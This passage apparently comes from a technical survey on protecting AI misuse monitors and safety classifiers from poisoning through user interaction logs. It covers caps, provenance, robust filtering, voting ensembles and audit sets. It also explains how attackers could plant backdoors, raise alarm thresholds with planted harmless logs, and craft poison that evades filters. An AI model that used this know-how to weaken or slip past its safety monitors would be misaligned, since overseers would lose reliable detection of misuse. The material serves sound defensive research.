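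Retraining is simple in a system like Sangfor's, which trains each version from scratch. A developer who keeps training the same monitor has to go back to the last version from before the poisoning and redo all the later training. Extra training on clean data is less reliable, because the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments faded quickly in some cases and slowly in others.

Deleting the poisoned examples may not undo all the damage. If the poisoned monitor helped select conversations or assign pseudo-labels, later training data from honest users may still repeat its mistakes. The developer should rescore that data with a monitor retrained without the suspect source and send examples whose scores change a lot to reviewers. Comparing the two monitors can also help investigators work out the attacker's goal.

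### Uber's Persona Guardrail

*Persona Guardrail*, which Uber's engineers published in October 2026, describes a production system with several of these controls. The system protects AI agents that have a narrow job, such as booking rides. A general language model reads a written list of the requests an agent should handle and decides whether to allow or block each message. When the guardrail makes mistakes, Uber mainly revises the list and leaves the model unchanged.

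In tests on four simulated agents, the first version of the list caught 83.3% of requests outside an agent's job. After the engineers revised the list once based on its errors, the guardrail caught 93.5% and still wrongly blocked about 3.6% of legitimate messages. They had also considered a fine-tuned classifier, but it did worse on agents missing from its training data and needed regular retraining.

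User traffic can prompt an investigation but never changes the policy automatically. Uber limits how many examples can come from each source, removes duplicates and tracks provenance. It then divides the examples into a discovery pool for finding improvements and validation pools for testing them. Variants from the same attack campaign always go into the same pool. If a campaign appeared in both discovery and validation, a revision that fitted only that campaign would seem to work on new attacks, and mislabelled examples in the validation pool could make a harmful revision look like an improvement.

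At Uber, an automated tool proposes revisions to a draft guardrail policy, but it cannot change labels or approve its own proposals. Each new policy must pass tests on curated examples, attacks and live traffic. After human review, it runs alongside the current policy without affecting users, then takes over a limited share of decisions. If something goes wrong, Uber restores the previous version. The engineers report that the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages in production and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of those it should block.

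This design makes backdoors much harder to plant through user traffic because a reviewer can read its written rules, unlike a fault in a model's weights. An attacker could still try to get the list widened by sending many borderline requests that look like a legitimate new use. The engineers did not test this, and the language model could also have a fault from its earlier training.

The approach is less suitable for a general chatbot, because nobody can list all its legitimate uses. A developer could list forbidden requests instead, but this did much worse in Uber's tests. Using that list, the guardrail wrongly blocked 8.7% of legitimate messages and caught 87.2% of attacks, compared with 97.0% of attacks using the revised list of permitted requests.

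### Training without raw logs

A developer can keep users' text out of the training set by using synthetic conversations, as Cunningham and colleagues did, or by paying people to write examples. Users can then affect the monitor only through any logs the developer uses to set its thresholds. However, the paid writers could poison the data themselves.

The main drawback of synthetic data is that the developer has to think of each kind of misuse first. Generating the examples can also be difficult. When Uber's engineers built a test set of 2,180 messages, mostly synthetic, the language model they used refused to write attacks. They filled in templates instead, which gave them exact control but only a few kinds of attack.

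Training a monitor on some subjects may require real conversations. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) argues that detecting a mental health crisis requires authentic examples from vulnerable people. Paid writers may not reproduce the indirect way people often describe distress.

Developers can also use logs to discover new misuse without training on the text. Staff study the suspicious conversations and write a general description of the threat, and a language model generates training examples from this description alone. A planted phrase or unusual format would probably not reach the generated examples unless the staff mistook it for part of the threat. The description would also leave out some useful detail. Sangfor's system gives the language models real examples as well as a description, which preserves more of that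 detail but could also let poison into the training data.

The best data source depends on how quickly the misuse changes. Requests for help with a known weapon change slowly, so synthetic data may cover them well. New jailbreaks spread through real use within days, and a developer who ignored the logs would learn about them late. For jailbreaks, it seems better to train on a small, capped sample of logs that staff have reviewed.

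### The conflict with privacy

Limiting how much data each user contributes and tracing data to its source both require information that can identify users, which privacy rules encourage developers to remove. The NSA recommends both provenance tracking and anonymisation but does not explain how to reconcile them. For example, once Anthropic has removed user IDs from rated conversations, it is harder to tell whether a hundred ratings came from one person.

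A developer can reduce the conflict by replacing each account's identity with a code and storing the key separately. The developer can enforce caps and delete everything from one source using the code alone, so only investigators need the key. Uber keeps raw conversations out of its routine statistics. It samples and redacts the material it keeps for improving the guardrail, restricts access to it and deletes it after a set period. Codes do not make people anonymous, because someone with access to the training data could combine several conversations under one code and work out who wrote them.

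The trained monitor can also reveal whose conversations it learned from. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a copy of a conversation tries to find out whether it was in the training set. Hughes and colleagues compared the monitor with a reference classifier trained on similar but separate data:

signal = log p_monitor(label) − log p_reference(label)

Here p is the probability each classifier gives to the conversation's true label. If both are almost certain, say 0.99 and 0.98, the signal is only 0.01. If the monitor gives 0.90 for an ambiguous conversation and the reference gives 0.50, the signal is 0.59, which suggests the monitor memorised the answer. The researchers therefore focused on conversations that a third classifier found hard to label.

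With a monitor for emotional distress, the attack identified 19% of the training conversations labelled as distressed, while wrongly identifying 5% of conversations outside the training set. This was 3.5 times as many as existing methods. Because the attack targets ambiguous conversations, the rate for the whole training set is probably lower. But developers also seek out ambiguous conversations. For example, OpenAI's 2022 selection method favoured items that its current model scored near 0.5.

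The attacker needs the monitor's probabilities, so a service that shows users only whether it refused a request reveals less. False alarms also limit the attack. An attacker who tested 10,000 conversations, 100 of them from the training set, would correctly identify 19 as training data and wrongly identify 495. The danger is greater when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that a particular person's conversation was used.

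Hughes and colleagues found no distinctive content that would let a developer filter out the vulnerable conversations. Adding a little random noise to the monitor's scores reduced the attack's AUROC by two to five points and the monitor's accuracy by less than one point. Duplicates made the leak worse. Including each training conversation twice raised the AUROC for ambiguous conversations by 0.11, while adding paraphrases instead lowered it by at least 0.08. Removing duplicates therefore protects users' privacy as well as limiting poison.

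### What do law and official guidance require?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system continues to learn after its release, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The article does not prescribe caps, provenance records or any other specific control.

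These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products. A monitor for a general chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, but one that forms part of a hiring system might have to meet the same requirements as the rest of that system.

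American guidance is more detailed but voluntary. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes poisoning attacks that cause general damage, which ordinary performance measures usually reveal, from those that affect only chosen cases. It warns that attackers can poison detectors in industrial plants when operators retrain them on data from daily operation. It also considers attackers who control examples but not labels a realistic threat. NIST suggests cleaning training data first, then protecting the cleaned version with provenance and integrity checks.

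The NSA advises developers to retest a model whenever they add new data or user feedback. Two of its other suggestions are less convincing for monitors. It recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needed. It also says that gradual changes in performance are more likely to come from ordinary changes in use, and abrupt ones from an attack. But Rubinstein and colleagues' attacks on network alarms worked better when the attacker added junk traffic gradually, so a developer who followed this rule could overlook a gradual attack.

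## Can robust statistics remove or outvote poisoned examples?

An attacker who buys enough accounts can get around limits on each source. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is bad, offers defences that don't depend on who wrote each example. A developer can use it to remove groups of examples that have an unusual influence on a monitor, or to limit the influence of any small group.

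### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far. Suppose nine conversations contain 100, 200 and so on up to 900 words, so that their mean and median are both 500. If someone adds a conversation of a million words, the mean rises to 100,450 and the median to 550. A single bad example can move the mean as far as the attacker likes, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero. The attacker would have to control half of the data to do the same to the median.

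Smaller amounts of bad data still affect the median. If 20% of the values are planted and very large, the median moves to the 62.5th percentile of the genuine values.

### How planted logs move an alarm threshold

Developers often set an alarm threshold by choosing the share of harmless traffic they are willing to flag. Suppose the target is 1% of 10,000 harmless logs, which puts the threshold just below the 100th-highest score. An attacker then adds 100 harmless logs that score higher than any genuine one. The 1% target now allows 101 flags among 10,100 logs, and the planted logs account for 100 of them. The threshold therefore rises to just below the highest genuine score, leaving only one genuine log above it.

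| Planted high-scoring logs | Logs flagged | Genuine logs flagged | Real false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 101 | 1 | 0.01% |

One more planted log would push the threshold above every genuine score and let the attacker control its value. The threshold's breakdown point is therefore about 1%, the same as the chosen false positive rate. If a developer allows a false positive rate of only 0.1%, as Cunningham and colleagues did, the breakdown point falls to about 0.1%.

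The monitor then misses more attacks, but the planted logs really are harmless, so a reviewer who checked their labels would find nothing wrong. The main difficulty is that outsiders can't see scores, so an attacker would probably need to submit many more than 100 logs.

Lowering the threshold to cause false alarms is much harder. An attacker would have to add 10,000 low-scoring logs to raise the number of genuine logs flagged from 100 to 200.

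A developer can prevent both attacks by setting the threshold on trusted conversations, such as ones that employees or paid testers wrote. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, used 256 clean examples to set the thresholds for a method that detects backdoored inputs. They aimed to flag 5% of harmless inputs, or about 13 of the 256. Lower targets need far more trusted data. At a target of 0.1%, a trusted set of 10,000 would leave only 10 examples above the threshold, and the real rate would typically differ from the target by about a third through chance alone.

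Trusted conversations may also be blander than real ones, in which case the monitor will flag more live traffic than intended. If the developer then raises the threshold until the monitor flags the intended share of live traffic, outsiders can influence the threshold again.

### Outliers in thousands of dimensions

A threshold depends on one number per conversation, but a probe uses thousands of activations. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why this makes outliers harder to find. In its example, points follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d directions, so a typical point lies about √d from the centre. If d is 4,000, that distance is about 63.

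Suppose an attacker supplies 1% of the points and places them all 63 units from the centre in the same direction, which is not unusually far out. If the shift is spread evenly over the 4,000 coordinates, each planted point is off by only one unit in each coordinate, and about a third of honest points are farther out than that. A developer who removed outliers one coordinate at a time would find nothing suspicious. But the small shifts add up across the coordinates, and the planted points move the mean by 0.63 units. Using the median of each coordinate instead of the mean is slightly worse, with an error of about 0.8.

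The planted points do leave a trace, because the variance along their shared direction rises from 1 to about 40. Any group that moves the mean has a similar effect. If a share ε of the data moves the mean by δ, those points must lie about δ/ε from the centre on average in the direction of the shift. They therefore add at least this much to the variance in that direction:

ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

Filtering uses the variance of the data to limit how far planted points can move the mean. The developer finds the direction in which the data varies most and compares the variance there with what clean data should show. If the two are close, no planted group can have moved the mean far, and the developer can use the ordinary mean. If the variance is too high, the developer removes some of the points farthest out in that direction and repeats the process. This also removes some clean points, but Diakonikolas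 and Kane show that a developer can design the filter to remove more planted points than clean ones.

The table shows how the guaranteed error grows under different assumptions about the clean data. It leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give the error's exact size.

| Method and assumption | Error grows as | At ε = 1% and d = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of each coordinate, normal distribution | ε√d | 0.63 |
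| Robust estimate, limited variance in every direction | √ε | 0.10 |
| Robust estimate, equal variance and few extreme values | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Best possible for a normal distribution | ε | 0.01 |

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) gives an algorithm that reaches the limit in the last row, to within a constant factor, in time almost proportional to the amount of data. No method can reduce the error to zero by collecting more data while ε stays the same.

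The guarantees also require a lot of data. Ignoring constants, the guarantee in the second row requires about d/ε examples and the one in the third about d/ε², which here means 400,000 and 40 million. HaloScope's training set for TruthfulQA had 512 replies. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) made filtering fast enough for hundreds of dimensions. A developer might therefore first reduce the activations to a few hundred dimensions, preferably using directions learned from trusted data.

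Similar methods can estimate a covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. This would help detectors such as HaloScope, which depend on the directions of greatest variance. But 4,000 activations have about eight million variances and covariances, so estimating the matrix takes even more data than estimating the mean.

### Filtering by effect on training

A planted example matters because of its effect on the trained monitor. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, measure this effect with gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers that shows how changing each of the model's settings would change its error on that example. The developer trains the model as usual, calculates a gradient g for every training example and finds the direction v in which the gradients vary most. Each example then gets a score, where ḡ is the average gradient:

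score = ((g − ḡ) · v)²

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores, retrains the model and repeats the process. If the clean gradients don't vary too much in any direction, the remaining error is proportional to √ε and does not grow with the number of parameters.

SEVER prevented most of the damage from poisoning in a test on a spam filter trained on 4,137 Enron emails, but the filter's error rate still more than doubled. The filter misclassified 3% of test emails without poisoning. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, it misclassified at most 7.3% with SEVER and 13.4% to 20.5% with the other defences, each measured against the attack that raised its error most.

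At 3% poisoning, SEVER's error reached 13.5% after two rounds of removal. SEVER missed some planted emails because the model classified them correctly at first, which gave them a gradient of zero. After SEVER removed other planted emails, the model began to misclassify these, which raised their outlier scores. A third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less.

SEVER is practical for a probe with 4,000 weights. A guardrail the size of Sangfor's has 1.7 billion parameters, so the gradients of 100,000 examples would contain 170 trillion numbers, and a developer would have to use only part of each gradient.

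SEVER's guarantee concerns the model's average error, which a backdoor hardly changes. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) tried several methods of this kind, including SEVER, on backdoored image classifiers and found that they could not reliably detect the poisoned images.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for poisoned examples in a trained network's internal representations. A trigger predicts the attacker's chosen label very well, so the network learns to represent it strongly. Poisoned images can therefore stand apart from the rest of their class in these representations, even when they are hard to distinguish by their pixels. The developer trains a network on all the data, finds the direction of greatest variance within each class, removes the examples that lie farthest out along it, and trains a new network on the rest.

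The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class. In many runs the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but the share of triggered test images that the network misclassified still fell from 74% to 2%. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets". That result is encouraging for misuse monitors, because their "harmful" class also covers many kinds of request.

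The method is guaranteed to separate poisoned from clean examples if their averages are far enough apart:

(distance between averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here σ² is the largest variance in any direction within either group. The table shows the distance for 250 poisoned examples.

| Examples with the same label | Poisoning rate | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 11σ |
| 25,000 | 1% | 24σ |
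| 100,000 | 0.25% | 49σ |

The filter may also work at shorter distances. But a backdoor needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples in a large training set as in a small one, so the guarantee's conditions become harder to meet as the developer collects more data.

Correctly labelled poison can defeat the method. In tests reported in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the filter picked out 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most class pairs tested, it found no poisoned images, although a random choice of 135 would have included about 17. The network represented the poisoned images much like the clean ones. Outsiders who cannot set labels would have to use correctly labelled examples, so this result may be more relevant to interaction logs than the filter's original tests.

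### Attackers who plan for the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five common filters, each of which removed the 5% of examples in each class that it scored as most suspicious. The filters stopped every earlier attack the researchers tried. The researchers then designed new attacks to evade the filters. With 3% of the data poisoned, these attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, whichever filter the developer used.

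These attacks succeed partly because the filters learn what is normal from data that already includes the poison. A poisoned example does not look isolated if the attacker has planted others near it. The table compares the assumptions behind different filters.

| Method | Removes poison that | Can miss poison that |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the class average | Lies far from the rest of its class | Stays within the normal range |
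| Distance from nearest neighbours | Is isolated | Forms a tight group |
| High training error | The model cannot fit | The model has learned to classify as the attacker wants |
| SEVER | Pulls the model's settings in a shared direction | Has little effect on the current model |
| Spectral signatures | Differs from its class more than clean examples differ from one another | The network represents like clean examples |

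The attackers in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and they could choose word counts that might not correspond to any readable text. A chatbot user has none of this knowledge and has to write something that passes for a conversation. Filters are therefore still useful against careless attackers, but data that passes a filter may still be poisoned.

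Diakonikolas and colleagues used the same attack algorithm in their spam tests, and SEVER did much better against it than the five filters. But Koh and colleagues had not designed their attacks to defeat SEVER, and an attack designed to do so might do more damage.

### Why rare misuse looks like poison

All these filters treat unusual examples as suspicious, and examples of a new kind of misuse are also unusual. Suppose 10,000 training examples are labelled "harmful", including 200 examples of a new jailbreak and 100 poisoned examples. Both groups lie equally far from the rest but in different directions. The jailbreak group is twice as large, so it adds about twice as much variance, and the direction of greatest variance will point towards it.

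A developer who uses spectral signatures has to estimate the poisoning rate, and the method then removes 1.5 times that share of each class. With a correct estimate of 1%, it would remove 150 examples. All 150 would probably come from the new jailbreak, leaving only 50 examples of it in the training set along with all 100 poisoned ones.

Sending the 150 examples to reviewers would be safer and would take two and a half hours at a minute each. Reviewers can recognise a jailbreak, and provenance records can help them judge the other examples, because a group of similar conversations from 180 unrelated accounts is more likely to be a real trend than one from three accounts. The developer could then exclude the jailbreak from the calculation and run the filter again, which might reveal the poisoned group.

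### Tests of filters on language models

Recent results on language models are mostly discouraging. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested spectral signatures on models that write code, using poisoned examples without an explicit trigger. The best F1 score was 0.34 out of 1, when 20% of the data was poisoned. Flagging every example would have scored 0.33. On clean data, the method still flagged about 10% of examples.

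Better settings might help, since *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that the usual settings were not the best in more than two-thirds of attack scenarios. But a developer who does not know what the attack looks like cannot easily tell which settings would catch it.

The poisoning rate matters too. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that spectral signatures had an AUROC of only 54.5% on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning. A second method, which groups similar examples and treats small groups as suspicious, flagged nothing because half of the affected class was poisoned. The paper does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but the scoring formula suggests a possible reason. When half of a class is poisoned, its average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both are equally far from it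 and get similar scores. Tran and colleagues poisoned a much smaller share of the class.

Very small groups of poisoned examples are also hard to detect, so *GradSentry* (2026), a filter for fine-tuning data, avoids comparing examples with one another. It arranges each example's gradient as a table of numbers and measures whether the variation is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. The variation tended to be more evenly spread in poisoned examples. Such a method could in principle detect a single poisoned example, but an attacker who knew about it might be able to imitate the gradients of clean data.

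Liu and Zou's test is the closest to a safety monitor because it includes classifiers of toxic text. Their method checks inputs while the classifier is in use, without changing the training data. It prompts the classifier to give a short reason with its verdict, then measures how much of the reason's wording comes from the input. A backdoored classifier often gives reasons that have little to do with the text. Across two 7-billion-parameter models, five datasets and four kinds of attack, this check detected triggered inputs better than every other method in the comparison. It was less reliable when the attacker had also trained the classifier to give plausible reasons, and an additional check only partly restored its reliability. The method cannot be used with probes or other monitors that output only a score.

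Nobody appears to have published a test of SEVER or spectral signatures on a safety monitor trained on user conversations. A 2026 survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, still lists both among the established defences against poisoning but contains no new tests of them.

### Outvoting the poison

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the influence of poisoned examples without trying to find them. The developer divides the training set into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote of the models' predictions. A hash function, which is a fixed calculation on an example's content, assigns each example to a shard. A planted example therefore enters only one shard and cannot move other examples between shards, so it can change at most one model's vote.

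This gives a guarantee for each verdict:

planted examples tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

The formula sometimes subtracts one more vote to allow for ties. Suppose 101 models vote 80 to 21 that a conversation is harmful. The difference is 59, so the verdict tolerates 29 planted examples. If they changed 29 votes, the result would be 51 to 50, and one more would reverse it. A vote of 55 to 46 tolerates only four. If an insider alters an existing example, that counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong to a different shard.

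The developer could instead assign shards by account, so that everything from one account goes to the same model. The same vote would then tolerate 29 malicious accounts, however many conversations each had submitted. But 30 new accounts verified with US phone numbers would cost about $8 at the prices in the Cambridge study. The developer would therefore have to link related accounts first and put each group in a single shard.

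The guarantee covers any kind of poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this includes backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee is only that removing up to 29 planted examples would not have changed the verdict, which could still be wrong.

Real attacks would probably need more examples than the guarantee assumes, because one planted example rarely changes a model's vote. If each model took 32 mislabelled examples to corrupt, as in Bowers and colleagues' experiments, changing 30 votes would take at least 960. But models trained on small shards might be easier to corrupt.

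Processing the data before dividing it into shards can also break the guarantee. If HaloScope assigned pseudo-labels using the whole log, one planted reply could affect labels in every shard. For the same reason, all synthetic conversations made from one example have to go into the same shard.

### What voting costs

With 101 models, each learns from about 1% of the data. The table shows how this affected Levine and Feizi's image classifiers. The last column gives the number of training images that could be planted or deleted with the vote still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

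| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | Not reached |

Voting recovers much, but not all, of the accuracy that the individual models lose. Tran and colleagues' network, which had a different design and was trained on the full training set, reached about 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding models can weaken the guarantee, because the predictions of less accurate models differ more, which makes the votes closer.

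Training a separate model on each shard of the data and taking a majority vote weakens detection of rare misuse most. If the training set has 50 examples of one kind of attack, randomly assigning them to 101 shards would leave about 61 shards with none. The models trained on those shards could outvote the 40 or so that had learned to recognise the attack.

Sharing trusted data between the models reduces this loss of accuracy. In another version of the method, Levine and Feizi let every model learn from all the images but only from the labels in its own shard. A vote of 50 models reached 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 25 false training labels could not change its answer for half of the test images. This version assumes that the attacker can change labels but not content, which describes a dishonest labeller better than a user.

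Developers may not need so many models to resist false labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change to alter each model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. On CIFAR-10, its guarantee for 10 models covered up to 26.5% more false labels than the older guarantee for 1,000 models. The paper's main results are for idealised, infinitely wide neural networks.

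*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to classify something correctly, a training set of N examples can generally tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, voting among models that learn as efficiently as possible is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. For a monitor that needs 1,000 examples, the limit would be about 100 poisoned examples in a training set of 100,000, and about 1,000 in a million. Collecting more data would therefore make a monitor that uses voting safer, though it hardly helps with ordinary training.

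### Voting with language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the guarantee to models that write text. In its backdoor experiments, voting cut the attack's success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The method could also guarantee some of an AI agent's tool choices when an attacker had changed up to 0.5% of the training data. The main drawback was the computation needed to run many language models for every reply.

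Monitors are in one respect easier to protect than models that write text, because a monitor usually chooses between two verdicts, while a model that writes text makes a new choice at every word or word fragment. Ghitu and Wicker cite earlier work in which Pei and colleagues used sharding and voting to give text classifiers guaranteed protection against trigger words. Nobody appears to have published a test of certified voting on a monitor trained on interaction logs.

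A developer could start with probes, which would take the least compute. A set of 101 linear probes, each with 4,000 activations as input, would have about 404,000 weights in total, far fewer than even a small language model. The probes could all use the same activations, so the language model would have to process each conversation only once. The guarantee would hold only if the developer had not trained that language model on the same logs.

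## What can a held-out audit set detect?

An audit set tests the monitor after training, whereas caps, filters and voting limit what poison can do during training. A developer can therefore use an audit set without knowing where the poison came from or how it works. The spam-filter defence applied the same idea to one training email at a time, rejecting those that made the filter less accurate on trusted mail. But an audit set can reveal damage only on the kinds of conversation it contains, and even there, damage limited to a few conversations may be too small to notice.

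### How a release gate works

A release gate is a test that each new version of a monitor must pass before it goes into use. The developer freezes the audit set and sets limits on how much worse the new version may be than the current one, for instance a miss rate at most one percentage point higher. Setting these limits in advance stops the developer from excusing a slightly bad result after weeks of work on an update. If a version passes but causes trouble in use, the developer rolls back to the previous one, but this may not be enough. If poison built up over five releases, the previous version will still contain most of it.

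*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš et al., 2019) describes a system that automates such gates. Its rules use the accuracy of the new and old versions and the share of items on which they disagree. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so a developer can do it on any amount of live traffic. If two versions of a monitor disagree on 0.1% of a million conversations, reviewers have 1,000 to read. A backdoor in the new version would show up among them if someone had used its trigger in that traffic and the old version did not have the same backdoor.

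Measuring accuracy itself takes many labels. To estimate it to within ε, with a probability of at most δ that the estimate is too far off, Renggli and colleagues' basic method needs

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a precision of one point and δ = 0.0001, n is about 46,000 labels, which would take 767 hours at one minute per conversation. A precision of five points requires about 1,840 labels.

### Why is a random split of the log not independent?

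The easiest test set to make is a random tenth of the log, held back from training, but it will contain poisoned examples too. If 250 harmful conversations in the log are labeled "harmless", about 25 of them will end up in the test set with that label. A backdoored monitor would then score better on those items than a sound one.

Random splits are also too easy a test when nobody has attacked the data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes to recognise malicious prompts from 18 public datasets. With one language model, the AUROC was 99.7% on new prompts from the training datasets and 91.2% on datasets the probe had never seen. For six datasets with their own test sets, leaving the whole dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 points.

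The probes could partly rely on features that identify a prompt's source dataset. A separate classifier identified the source with 96.6% accuracy, and many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so the source was often enough to label a prompt. This doesn't fully explain the gap, which also appeared in datasets that contained both kinds. Interaction logs contain similar shortcuts, such as the templated prompts that make up much of WildChat.

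A developer can make the test more independent by keeping related conversations on the same side of the split.

| Split by | What stays together | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Everything from one customer, app or channel | A monitor that has learned a source's format instead of signs of harm |
| Account | Everything from one account or linked group | A monitor that has memorised one person's or campaign's examples |
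| Time | Everything after a chosen date | A monitor that fails on newer kinds of misuse |

Uber keeps all variants from a campaign in one pool, which is a version of the account split. This fails if the attacker's accounts look unrelated, so people also need to label each audit item afresh, without copying the label from the training pipeline.

Splitting the data by time can show whether a detector gets worse on later jailbreaks. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A random split would have mixed later jailbreaks into the training data and hidden most of this decline.

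### How many items does an audit need?

If a monitor errs on a share p of conversations, the probability that n randomly chosen conversations include no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer who finds no errors in 300 conversations can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. The same formula gives the number of conversations needed to see a rare fault at least once with a given probability.

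| Share of conversations affected | Items needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Review time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 50,000 hours |

A fault that appears only once in an audit set can go unnoticed. A monitor with 95% accuracy makes about 1,500 errors on 30,000 items, and one more would look like the others.

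Checking a group that the developer has thought of takes far fewer examples than covering groups nobody has thought of. If a monitor normally catches 85% of requests for malware but misses all 20 in the audit set, chance is not a plausible explanation.

Even a very large audit set cannot reveal a backdoor if none of its items contains the trigger, and random samples of traffic may not contain the trigger until the attacker uses it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict rare failures from smaller tests by measuring how likely each test query is to produce a bad reply and extrapolating from the highest probabilities, in some cases to a thousand times as many queries. This could help with rare natural failures, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test queries. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning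 Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find, though they think data poisoning alone would probably not achieve this.

### Why does overall accuracy hide narrow damage?

Suppose requests about one chemical make up 0.5% of an audit set of 2,000 items, and poisoning makes the monitor fail on all of them. Overall accuracy falls by at most half a point. At 95% accuracy, the standard error, which measures the typical effect of chance on the result, is

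√(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000) ≈ 0.49 points

The damage is therefore about as large as the ordinary difference between two random audit sets. Comparing the old and new versions of the monitor item by item would be more informative, because it would reveal up to ten new errors, all about the same chemical.

Overall accuracy is even less useful on ordinary traffic. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate.

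*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) proves that if an attack affects only one class, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than that class's share of the items. Dahme tested this on a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. He relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, as cars. The classifier then identified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

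Those 48 recordings were about 26% of the trucks in the training data, so the attack was much less subtle than it appears from the 0.5% figure. It is also a little odd that accuracy didn't change, because if the clean classifier had recognised nearly all trucks, missing 96% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. The clean classifier may already have misidentified many trucks, since always answering "car" would have been right about 84% of the time. Dahme also ran each setting only three times. These doubts apply to the size of the measured damage but not to the mathematical limit.

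Dahme notes that separate scores for each class would have exposed the changed labels but would not reveal a backdoor. For a misuse monitor, this means reporting misses and false alarms separately for each kind of misuse, language and customer. With 20 groups and 300 items in each, the audit set would need 6,000 items. An attacker can still target something narrower than any of these groups.

### Testing and repairing a monitor as traffic changes

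*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) combines a release gate with an alarm that needs no labels. The system leaves an existing safety classifier unchanged and trains two probes on the classifier's activations. One probe estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. It also raises an alarm if the probes flag verdicts as doubtful clearly more often than in normal traffic.

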